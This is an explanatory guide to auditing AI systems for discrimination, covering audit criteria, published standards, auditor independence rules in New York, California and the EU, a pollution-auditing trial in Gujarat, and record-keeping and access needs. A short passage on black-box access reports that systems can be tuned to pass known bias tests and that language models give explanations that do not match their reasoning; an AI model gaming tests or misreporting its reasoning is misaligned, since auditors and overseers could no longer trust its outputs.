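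**Does the system use forbidden inputs?** The auditor needs the list of inputs from the version in use, because the design document may be out of date. Even if a forbidden input has been removed, the remaining ones may reveal the same information. Riksrevisjonen therefore rejects "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it never receives the protected characteristics. But the law sometimes requires a characteristic that would be suspect elsewhere, as when a pension agency has to know people's ages.

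**Does the deployer use the system only for its approved purpose?** An agency might approve a tool for deciding which claims to read first, and its caseworkers gradually start refusing claims because of a bad score. The auditor can check for this by comparing the approval with recent decisions and talking to the caseworkers.

**Who signed off, and what did they know?** The *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), from the non-profit ForHumanity, requires evidence that decision-makers knew the arguments on each side and that staff presented them without bias. A signature is weak evidence of approval if the signer had no power to refuse, and Lam and colleagues also require the accountable person or committee to have influence over changes to the product.

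If the deployer fails this check, the auditor may still measure outcomes to find out who was harmed, but good results do not change the finding.

An auditor can settle factual questions, such as whether the system uses postcode as an input or whether it was approved before launch. A court may have to decide what the law means, for instance whether using a close proxy for ethnic origin is direct discrimination. Other questions are for a legislature, such as whether a welfare agency should be allowed to profile claimants for fraud at all.

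When the law is unsettled, the auditor can state the legal assumption in the finding, for example "met, if the 2019 regulation covers automated selection". The reader then knows which part of the result a court could overturn.

ForHumanity takes its list of protected characteristics from local law so that elected officials decide such questions. It says it would omit gender equality from its criteria in a jurisdiction that does not hold that principle. A pass under such a scheme therefore means that the system meets the local rules, even if those rules are weak.

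### What an auditor can check about public trust

Deployers and regulators often hope that audits will increase public trust. A survey can measure how much people trust a system, but that trust may be misplaced. A woman rejected by a tool usually sees only her own result, so she may trust the tool even if it treats women badly. People may also distrust a fair tool because they have read about a bad one. An auditor should therefore check whether the deployer has given people good reason to trust the system.

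- **Public notice.** The auditor goes through the application as an ordinary person would, including on a phone, and sees whether the notice appears before the decision and makes sense. A notice that exists only in a privacy policy is easy to miss.
- **Published results.** The auditor checks that the published figures match the underlying ones and cover the system, period and settings actually in use. Lam and colleagues report that most auditing efforts publish neither their results nor their procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients.
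- **A working route to challenge decisions.** The auditor follows a sample of challenges from arrival to outcome. It matters whether the reviewer looked at the evidence again and had the power to change the decision. If the reviewers upheld all 300 decisions that people challenged, the auditor should read some of the files.
- **Complaint records.** Few complaints may mean that the system works well, or that people don't know they can complain. The auditor can compare the number of complaints with the number of adverse decisions, and ask advice centres what they hear from people who never complained formally.
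- **Consultation of affected people.** The auditor looks at whom the deployer consulted, whether it did so before the decision, and what it changed as a result. Interviews with those people are better evidence than the deployer's minutes.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Denmark's human rights institute. The guide recommends involving people who may be affected, or others who can speak for them, when judging how severe and likely the harms are. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the European Commission has also drafted a questionnaire for deployers that must carry out these assessments. A standard form would make the assessments easier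 to compare, but also easier to complete without much thought.

### The objection that audits manufacture comfort

Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power, an accounting scholar and longtime critic of the spread of auditing, who describes an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit starts to produce things that auditors can check, such as policies, logs and minutes. These may show little about how the organisation treats people. An agency could publish a notice, hold a consultation and answer every complaint on time, and still investigate the wrong people.

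Lam and colleagues cite another of Power's ideas, the "regress of mistrust". If people trust an organisation only because an auditor has approved it, they must then trust the auditor, whom someone else must check. Their answer is to publish the criteria and results so that outsiders can examine the audit themselves. But they also accept that criterion audits, like financial ones, exist to provide "comfort", and critics worry about comfort that is unearned.

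The usual reply is that nobody can enforce a vague principle. An agency that promises only to be fair can always say that it has been, but if it promises that a caseworker will review every challenge within ten days, a claimant who waited six weeks can prove it broke that promise. ForHumanity goes further and argues that yes-or-no criteria, checked by independent bodies, can create an "infrastructure of trust" like the one it sees in financial auditing.

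The reply shows that auditors need specific criteria, but not that any particular set is good enough. One way to test a criterion is to try to imagine a deployer that meets it and still discriminates. This is easy for "the agency has an AI ethics committee" and harder for "women with correct claims are no more likely to face an investigation than men with correct claims". A set of criteria should include some like the second, even though they take more work to check.

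### What existing standards test

An auditor does not have to write every criterion from scratch, but published standards test quite different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for *management systems*, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, lists the European version at the consultation stage. ETUC says this version is not intended to become a *harmonised standard* under the AI Act. Authorities presume that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the requirements of the Act which that standard covers. This presumption does not extend to discrimination law.

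The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), the EU's Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026. It is written for providers, so it barely covers how an employer or agency uses the AI system it bought.

Other standards deal with bias directly. IEEE (2024) describes its standard 7003-2024 as a set of processes for addressing bias when creating algorithms, including choosing data to check for bias and telling users which uses the algorithm was designed and validated for. According to IEEE's working group, the standard centres on a document called a "Bias Profile". The technical specification TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024) offers ways to reduce unwanted bias at each stage of a machine-learning system's life. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised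 bias?*, point out that TS 12791 is a specification rather than a full standard and avoids the question of what bias is.

The European bias standard, prEN 18283, was still a draft in late 2026, and its public consultation opened in October. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as under development, and Germany's standards body, DIN, lists an English draft dated November. According to the summary in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

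That wording could leave a gap. In the earlier example, a company trained a system to find employees who are rarely late, which put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage. The company might say that this difference was not "unwanted", because it wanted punctual employees and had specified them. But indirect discrimination does not depend on what the company wanted. The final text may deal with this, but for now an auditor should not substitute the draft's idea of bias for the legal one.

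| Standard or scheme | What an auditor can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the organisation has a working system for managing AI | The managers may approve a harmful rule |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Whether the developer identified and documented bias risks and the intended uses | The deployer may use the system differently |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Whether the organisation took steps to reduce unwanted bias at each stage | The steps may not work, or may target the wrong kind of bias |
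| prEN 18283 (draft) | Whether the organisation assessed and treated bias in the data and the model | The deployer's own specification may be the source of the problem |
| ForHumanity's schemes | Whether the organisation complies with each criterion, yes or no | The criteria may not cover the outcome that matters |

ForHumanity labels its criteria "shall", "should" or "may". A deployer must meet a "shall" criterion, but it can satisfy a "should" criterion either by doing what is recommended or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. The auditor would mark the deployer as compliant in either case, so a reader also needs to know which option the deployer chose.

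People also disagree about whether standards bodies should make these decisions. Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma in which the bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide for themselves what counts as bias, but may be unable to get everyone with a stake to agree. Confidentiality requirements on drafts also make the work hard for outsiders to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this with the Commission in November 2026.

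### Why a sound process can still discriminate

Suppose the employer in the example has a management system that would satisfy any of these standards. A committee meets every month, keeps a risk register and reviews the cut-off. It sees that raising the cut-off from 50 to 80 would lower the women's relative pass rate from 89 to 57 percent. It discusses this, records its reasons and approves the change because recruiters will have fewer applications to read. The committee has followed the procedure, but far fewer women get interviews. If the job doesn't require a score of 80, the employer has probably discriminated, and the minutes show that it knew the change would disadvantage women.

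The process can also work as intended but towards the wrong goal. Mökander and colleagues cite research attributing most serious errors in such systems to flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. A team could thoroughly check that a model predicts lateness equally well for every group without asking whether lateness was the right thing to predict.

Checking outcomes can reveal problems that paperwork does not. Napolitano describes how the campaign group Global Witness found a large gender gap in who saw job advertisements on Facebook. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the way Facebook's algorithm delivered these ads was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

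Process still matters because it shows who could have prevented a bad outcome and whether that outcome is likely to happen again. An auditor who finds equal pass rates but no controls to keep them equal has no reason to expect equal rates next year.

### Five criteria for a welfare agency

An agency that pays housing benefit might use a tool to score each claim for the likelihood of an error. Staff investigate the highest-scoring claims, and payments stop during the investigation. An auditor might use these five criteria, among others.

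| Principle and claim | Control | Evidence and test | Not met if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawful purpose.** The agency uses the score only to choose claims for investigation, as its legal authorisation allows. | The case system hides the score from staff who decide whether someone is entitled to benefit. | Read the authorisation; search the access logs; read 60 recent refusals. | The authorisation does not cover this use, or staff who decide entitlement saw the score. |
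| **Permitted inputs.** The tool does not use nationality, ethnic origin or a close proxy for either. | Staff check the inputs against a list before each new version. | List the inputs of the version in use; test whether the others can predict a forbidden one. | A forbidden input is present, or the agency has not assessed a close proxy. |
| **Equal treatment.** People with correct claims are about equally likely to face an investigation, whether they are women or men. | A manager compares the rates every quarter and can suspend the tool. | Recalculate the rates from investigation results and a random sample of other claims. | One rate is more than 1.25 times the other and the agency has no documented justification. |
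| **A real chance to challenge.** Someone with the power to restart payments reviews each challenge within ten working days. | The case system assigns a reviewer and warns of late cases. | Follow 50 challenges from arrival to outcome; phone the helpline as a claimant would. | Any review was late, or the reviewer lacked the power to restart payments. |
| **Consultation.** Before each major change, the agency consults claimants' groups and publishes its response to their objections. | Nobody can release a new version until the response is public. | Compare the dates of changes and consultations; interview the groups. | A change came before the consultation, or an objection has no published response. |

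The limits in the last column are examples, not legal thresholds. A regulator or the agency would have to set the actual limits before the audit and explain the choice. The auditor would also need to decide who counts as a "claimants' group", since an agency could otherwise consult only groups that agree with it.

The equal treatment criterion needs the random sample because the agency normally investigates only the claims that the tool selects, so it doesn't know which of the others are correct. Suppose the auditor estimates that 6 percent of women with correct claims were investigated, compared with 4 percent of men with correct claims. The women's rate is 1.5 times the men's, so the agency would have to show a documented justification, which a court might later reject.

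The first two criteria belong to the permissibility gate, so the agency cannot offset a failure on either with good results elsewhere. Total scores should be treated with care because they can hide such a failure. Riksrevisjonen rates each of its questions low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and turns the points into a percentage for each ethical principle. Only one of its six questions on equal treatment directly addresses whether the data and model lead to discrimination. A bought-in system rated lowest on that question and highest on the other five would still score 83 percent for equal treatment.

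## Choosing an independent and competent auditor

Even precise criteria leave room for judgement. In the welfare agency example, the auditor has to decide whether an input is a close proxy for ethnic origin and whether a documented justification is good enough. An auditor who hopes the agency will hire it again has a reason to decide in the agency's favour.

### What independence requires

Suppose the employer in the example asks five firms to bid for the audit of its screening tool:

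- Firm A advised the employer on its cut-off score six months ago.
- Firm B owns shares in the employer.
- Firm C offers a low fee, plus a bonus if the employer passes.
- Firm D had nothing to do with the tool but earns most of its income from running the employer's payroll.
- Firm E has audited the employer for the past eleven years.

The table shows how three sets of rules would treat these firms. New York City's rules cover bias audits of hiring tools. California's come from two 2026 laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The Act does not apply to employers, but it is the most specific of the three about an auditor's other work.

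| Firm | New York City | California | EU rules for large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advised on the cut-off | Barred, because it was involved in using the tool | Barred if it materially designed what it would now audit | Barred, because it did related work in the past 12 months |
| B: owns shares | Barred | Barred if the shares could reasonably be expected to impair its independence | Barred as a conflict of interest |
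| C: bonus for a pass | No specific ban, but it must be capable of impartial judgement | Barred for "independent verification organisations"; a general test for others | Barred |
| D: runs the payroll | No specific limit | General test | Allowed if the work is unrelated and creates no conflict of interest |
| E: eleven years as auditor | No limit | No limit | Barred after ten consecutive years |

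New York City's rules bar anyone who has ever helped to use, develop or distribute a tool from auditing it. They also treat a stake in the software company like a stake in the employer. This matters because a software company often has as much to lose from a bad audit result as its customers do.

California's AB 1405 also restricts movement between audit firms and the organisations they audit. An individual may not negotiate for a job with the audited organisation while working on the audit. The audit firm may not assign anyone who had a responsible role there in the same matter during the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the organisation for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped this, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit is finished.

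Under all three sets of rules, the audited organisation may still choose its auditor and pay the bill.

### California's registry and verification organisations

California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates an optional status for auditors with proven expertise. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must list the California laws they audit under, their certifications and the standards they apply. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years, and their reports must describe any material gaps in their evidence or access. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on independence and reports.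 The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

An *independent verification organisation* is an auditor that the agency has designated for its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It must consider whether the organisation has enough technical expertise and is free from the control of those it assesses. The organisation may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result. After its first year, it must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

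SB 813 does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A deployer therefore gets some legal benefit from an audit, but not immunity.

It is unclear whether these laws cover discrimination audits of deployers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws cover audits that examine the internal controls, processes or systems an organisation must have to obey state law. An audit of whether a California employer compares pass rates before changing a cut-off is probably covered, because that comparison is an internal control and state law forbids discriminatory hiring.

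But California's employment rules do not require this control. They only make testing, or the lack of it, usable as evidence, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Employers face practical pressure to audit anyway, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* indicates. A lawyer could still argue that the testing is useful but not "necessary". An auditor who only calculates impact ratios has a further argument, because ratios describe outcomes and not controls. The agency can adopt regulations to settle this. If it doesn't, a firm that plans to audit California employers in 2029 would be wise to register.

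It is also unclear whether AB 1405 covers auditors who act without a commission. The bill defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which doesn't really fit a newspaper running its own investigation, but the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Journalists who test a tool from outside don't usually examine internal controls, so the ban probably doesn't affect them. It is less clear that a researcher working from leaked internal documents would be exempt.

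Even if a discrimination audit is covered, being a verification organisation may be weak evidence that an auditor is qualified to do it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as a law about safety. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not require them to include discrimination lawyers or civil rights groups. An organisation could earn the designation for its work on cyberattacks while knowing very little about hiring.

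### The case for the laws, and who checks the auditors

Supporters see the two laws as groundwork for wider use of audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several California bills that at some stage would have required independent AI audits. By July 2026, none had become law with that requirement. One, AB 1018, would have made developers of tools for "consequential decisions" hire auditors. Business groups objected that AI auditors lacked common standards, professional discipline and the resources for complex work. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also complained of "no reliable standards" for who is qualified to test AI, and supported the bills because they would begin to set such standards.

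OpenAI supported both laws too. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025).

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois made annual independent audits compulsory in July 2026, but only for major developers of the most advanced AI. Neither Illinois nor California places this duty on employers that use hiring tools.

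In the local television report *California creates independent AI auditors*, Belsky (2026) asks who oversees the auditors. AB 1405 relies mostly on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. It can refer the case to the attorney general, and it can remove the auditor from the register after giving them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is an accountant in good standing, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

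The law does not require anyone to re-examine a sample of audits, and complaints will probably miss many errors. A rejected applicant cannot know that the auditor used the wrong cut-off, and the employer, who does know, has no reason to complain about a favourable report. The audit firm's own staff are the most likely to report errors, and the law at least forbids the firm from silencing or punishing them.

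### The Gujarat trial

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when someone checks auditors' work. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The system already had safeguards against conflicts of interest, which according to the UN Environment Programme included the power to decertify inaccurate auditors.

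In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers describe a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the trial changed the arrangement in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
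3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. *Unique study reduces pollution in India while calling conventional auditing markets* (2013) puts this sample at 20 percent of the audits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, but 59 percent actually did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, while the repeat measurements found only 19 percent in that range. In 29 percent of the ordinary reports, a plant was falsely shown to be within the limit.

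The plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do in full, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the tests. Anyone who reads an audit report can therefore check whether the fee could have paid for the work it describes.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the trial changed only how the audits worked and left the limits and penalties the same.

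### How far the result carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is the best available evidence on this question, and it gives reason to doubt that a register alone is enough. Gujarat already had certified auditors, rules against conflicts of interest and the power to remove bad auditors, but many auditors still reported false figures for the clients who paid them. California's scheme has similar safeguards, and clients choose and pay their auditors.

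However, the trial introduced the first three changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment may have mattered a great deal, or the repeat measurements may have produced most of the effect.

Discrimination is also harder to check than pollution, because part of the check is a matter of judgement. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. A second auditor can recalculate the women's pass rate from the employer's records, perhaps more easily than the engineer can repeat the measurement. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether the job requires a score of 80, so paying auditors a bonus for accuracy would make sense for the calculation but not for the judgement.

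An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.57 and still comply with New York City's audit law, so its auditor has less reason to invent a figure than an auditor in Gujarat had. Client pressure would more likely affect choices that look technical, such as which months of data to include or how to treat applicants who did not state their sex. Repeat checks should therefore cover these choices as well as the arithmetic.

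Local conditions also helped. 3ie points to court supervision of pollution control, active citizens and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system was not working. The regulator took part in the study from the start. Few AI regulators have a comparable history, and many have no power to assign auditors.

### Four ways to arrange an audit

The Gujarat reform changed both who paid the auditor and who chose it. These are separate decisions, as a comparison of four arrangements shows.

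| Arrangement | The auditor's incentive | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer chooses and pays | To please the client and win the next contract | Potentially full, by contract | Little public money; competition may push fees too low for proper work |
| A pooled fund pays | Less dependent on any one deployer, but still keen to please if deployers choose the auditor | Potentially full, if deployers must cooperate | A levy on deployers or a public grant, plus administration |
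| A regulator assigns the auditor | To satisfy the regulator | Strong, if the law compels deployers to cooperate | Staff to match auditors with deployers and check their work |
| Researchers or journalists work uncommissioned | To find something worth publishing | Often only what an applicant can see | Nothing for the deployer; universities, charities or newspapers pay |

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the AI company Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators of advanced AI would not depend financially on any one developer. For hiring tools, a fund could collect a small fee from each employer and pay auditors at fixed rates. But if employers could still pick their auditors, a firm with a reputation for leniency would get more work.

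Having a regulator assign auditors solves that problem but creates others. A regulator might assign an expert in credit scoring to a hiring tool because nobody else is free. A regulator that also audits public bodies may prefer not to embarrass another part of the government. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because many firms could do the same standard measurements, which is not yet true of AI audits.

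Uncommissioned researchers don't need the deployer's approval, so they can investigate organisations that would never volunteer for an audit. They have their own bias, because a finding of discrimination attracts more attention than a finding of none. Publishing their test plan before they start would help reduce this bias.

An employer that has to choose its own auditor today can still adapt measures used in Gujarat. It can agree to a fixed fee that covers the work and pay it in full before the result is known. It can also let employee representatives pick the auditor from a shortlist, and pay a second firm to repeat a randomly chosen part of the analysis. These measures make leniency less rewarding and easier to detect, although the employer retains some influence.

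### The skills a team needs

An independent auditor is of little use if they don't know what to look for. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge, partly because tests that measure what assessors intend are hard to build. AB 1405 requires a team to have the necessary skills collectively, which seems more realistic than expecting one person to have them all.

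To audit the employer in the example, the team needs a discrimination lawyer to identify the protected groups and the legal tests. A statistician has to judge whether a gap in pass rates could be due to chance, and how many applicants the team would need data on to tell. A software engineer has to find out which version of the tool and which settings produced last year's scores. Someone also has to interview recruiters and notice when they describe the official procedure instead of what they do.

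The team also needs an expert in the kind of decision being audited. For hiring, this might be an occupational psychologist, who can judge whether a score of 80 predicts good work. For loans, it would be someone who understands credit risk. Without such an expert, an auditor who finds a large gap between groups may have to accept the deployer's explanation for it. People from affected groups can add knowledge that the specialists lack. A blind applicant may notice within minutes that a timed test doesn't work with a screen reader, even when the pass rates include too few blind applicants to show a problem.

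Before signing a contract, the deployer or regulator should ask for the names of the people who will do the work, since the experts featured in a sales presentation do not always carry out the audit. It should also ask for an earlier report in which the firm found a serious fault, because a firm that has audited many clients without finding one is probably not looking hard enough.

### Standards for the auditors themselves

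ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older general standard for certification bodies. Under the two standards, a certification body must manage threats to its impartiality and may not consult on management systems. It must also show that its auditors understand AI, its risks and the relevant rules, and must allow enough time for each audit.

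ISO/IEC 42006 also partly addresses who checks the auditors. A national accreditation body can assess a certification body against the standard, and normally watches its auditors at work as part of the assessment. This is more active than waiting for complaints. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body, and the competence being assessed is in judging management systems, so a body could fully meet the standard without employing anyone who can tell whether a cut-off discriminates against women.

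Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a standing board in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that would develop auditing methods and keep them up to date. They argue that simply writing more standards can do harm, because the standards contradict each other and fall behind the technology. They compare the board to the bodies that have continuing responsibility for standards in aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting.

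California nearly created something similar. In mid-2026, SB 813 still provided for a seven-member commission to set standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise in health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's analysis suggested that working groups could draft the individual standards. The final law kept the working groups but assigned the setting of criteria to the Government Operations Agency.

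The Chamber's objection is a good reason to give a board specialist panels, with one for hiring and another for credit, rather than to do without a board. A shared method would make it harder for an auditor to choose whichever calculation suits the client. But the auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though they had a clear limit to measure against. A board for AI audits would probably achieve more if it could also obtain auditors' working papers and repeat a random sample of their analyses.

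## Collecting the records, personal data and system access

Even a competent auditor with no stake in the result can reach the wrong conclusion if records are missing. Suppose the employer in the example deletes rejected applications and gives its auditor only the records of the 100 men and 57 women who scored at least 80. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, the women's pass rate was 57 percent of the men's. If 1,750 men and 1,000 women applied, the two rates were almost identical. The auditor cannot tell which is true without knowing how many men and women applied.

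### The evidence file

An *evidence file* is the set of records, data and documents that a deployer keeps so that others can check its decisions. For the employer's screening tool, it should contain at least the following.

| Item | What it shows | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's version and settings, with dates | Which software produced each score | A product name that stays the same while the model behind it changes |
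| Every cut-off, with the date and the person who set it | Which rule applied to each applicant | Yearly averages that mix two cut-offs |
| Every application the tool scored, including rejected ones | How many people in each group applied and how many passed | Applications that someone removed as duplicates or unreadable |
| The recruiters' decision after each score, with their reasons | Whether recruiters follow the score or overrule it | The same reason pasted into hundreds of files |
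| The reason for using each input | Whether the employer considered how the input relates to the job | Reasons that staff wrote after the audit began |
| Complaints and what happened to them | Problems that statistics miss, such as a form that a blind applicant cannot complete | A complaints address that few applicants can find |
| The provider's test reports | What the provider tested, and on whose data | Tests that used a different cut-off or different applicants |

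An auditor can quickly test the file by picking a rejected applicant and reconstructing what happened to her. The auditor should be able to find her application, the version of the system that scored it, her score (say, 76), the cut-off that applied that day (say, 80), and the rejection email. If one of these is missing, the employer probably can't explain its other rejections either.

### How long deployers must keep records

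Minimum retention periods range from six months for logs under the EU's AI Act to four years under California's employment rules. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for three years from the date of each decision, and providers to keep each record for three years after creating it.

A provider may be able to delete its records before the employer's retention period ends. Suppose a provider writes the list of changes for version 4 in January 2027, and an employer still uses that version in December 2029. The provider may delete the list in January 2030, but the employer must keep its own records of that December's decisions until December 2032. The employer should therefore save a copy of everything the provider sends. The Colorado law requires only records that show compliance with its own duties, such as notices and human reviews, so a deployer might meet that requirement without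 keeping the data needed to compare women's and men's pass rates.

Data protection law can conflict with an audit's need for records, because European rules forbid keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires. An auditor should agree on a retention period with the deployer early on, and ask the deployer in writing to pause routine deletion until the audit is over.

### How much access an auditor needs

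Records show how a system treated past applicants. An auditor who also wants to know how it would treat others, and why, needs more access. With *query access*, often called black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs, runs them through the system and sees the results. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal calculations. Documents and interviews with staff can explain how people built and use the system.

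Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least query access. An auditor cannot establish what the finished system does from its training data, training procedure or basic design, because models that share these can still behave very differently. Queries give evidence about the finished system itself, reveal few trade secrets, work in much the same way for different products, and can cover situations that have not come up yet.

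Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For example, around 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify that weighting.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that queries alone are too weak:

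- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter.
- A system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them.
- The auditor can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that removes some applications before the model sees them.
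- Explanations are unreliable. When a language model explains its own decision, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

White-box access allows a more direct check. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit users' politics. If a second program cannot predict from the chatbot's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to treat the two differently. An auditor could run the same test for applicants' sex, but a successful prediction would not prove that the tool uses sex in the score.

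Providers may worry that deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest remote connections that let auditors run analyses without copying the model, or secure rooms on the company's premises. Auditors could also write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company would then run those tests on the real system. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

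The two positions overlap, because Cen and Alur agree that queries are not always sufficient. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern rare failures in large general-purpose models, such as a hidden ability to produce harmful content. Discrimination, however, usually affects ordinary cases, and indirect discrimination concerns results, so queries and good records are more useful for detecting it. For New York City's Local Law 144, Cen and Alur doubt that auditors who know what the applicants are like need more than query access. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that reading a system's code often reveals little, because people can assess the system only in use.

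Deeper access matters more when the auditor suspects direct discrimination or a hidden proxy. The table shows which questions each level of access can help answer.

| Access | Questions it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs only | Did a smaller share of women than men pass last year? | Whether the tool or the mix of applicants caused the gap |
| Queries of the auditor's choosing | Does the score drop if only a career break is added? | How often this affects real applicants, and what recruiters do next |
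| Internal model and data | Does the tool combine harmless-looking inputs into a proxy for ethnic origin? Did it learn from biased past decisions? | Why the employer chose its cut-off |
| Documents and staff | Who chose the cut-off, and did they know how it would affect women? | Whether the system works as staff describe |

Providers often refuse to share their models and training data, claiming trade secrecy. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, note that these claims are even harder to overcome when someone sues an employer and the model belongs to a software company outside the case. They propose a more modest request for claimants who want to show that a *less discriminatory alternative* exists, meaning another workable way of deciding that serves the same purpose with a smaller difference between groups. The claimant would need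 the test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The claimant could then train as few as seven small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. The researchers have tested this method only in small experiments on synthetic data, so a court may not accept the estimate, but the request is a reasonable fallback when a provider refuses everything else.

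### Finding out who belongs to which group

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who is in them, but many deployers do not record ethnic origin, disability or religion. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified version of a Dutch case. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so an agency looks for students who falsely claim to have moved out. Its system selects suspects by type of education, age and distance from the parents' home.

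None of these three factors refers directly to ethnic origin. To find out whether they act as a proxy for it, an auditor would test how well they predict students' ethnic origin, both separately and together, because the combination may predict it much better than any single factor. This requires ethnicity data, which the auditors in the real case did not have. They instead tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Van Bekkum considers such a test useful for a first impression, but not for finding discrimination against a specific ethnic group.

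The most direct way to get personal data is to ask applicants for it. The deployer can send a short voluntary form, separate from the application, and keep the answers away from recruiters. Some people will not answer, perhaps because they fear the employer will use the information against them. If their pass rates differ from those of people who answer, the audit's result will be inaccurate, though the auditor can calculate bounds on the error. In New York City, auditors may not use inferred data, according to Cen and Alur, so the city's rules leave out people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

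People may also describe themselves differently from how others see them. Van Bekkum notes that scholars disagree about whether to rely on self-description or fixed criteria, and that there is no established best practice. Self-description seems the better default, but a recruiter who discriminates by name reacts to what the name suggests, even if the applicant would describe themselves differently.

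A national statistics office may be able to help without revealing anyone's ethnicity to the deployer. The deployer sends the office a list of applicants and outcomes. The office links the list to its own records and returns only totals, such as how many people in each group applied and passed. This avoids the problem of unanswered forms, but the office needs legal authority to do it, and its categories may not match those in discrimination law. It may also withhold figures for very small groups. The auditor should specify the tables in advance, including separate figures for each cut-off, because another breakdown could take months.

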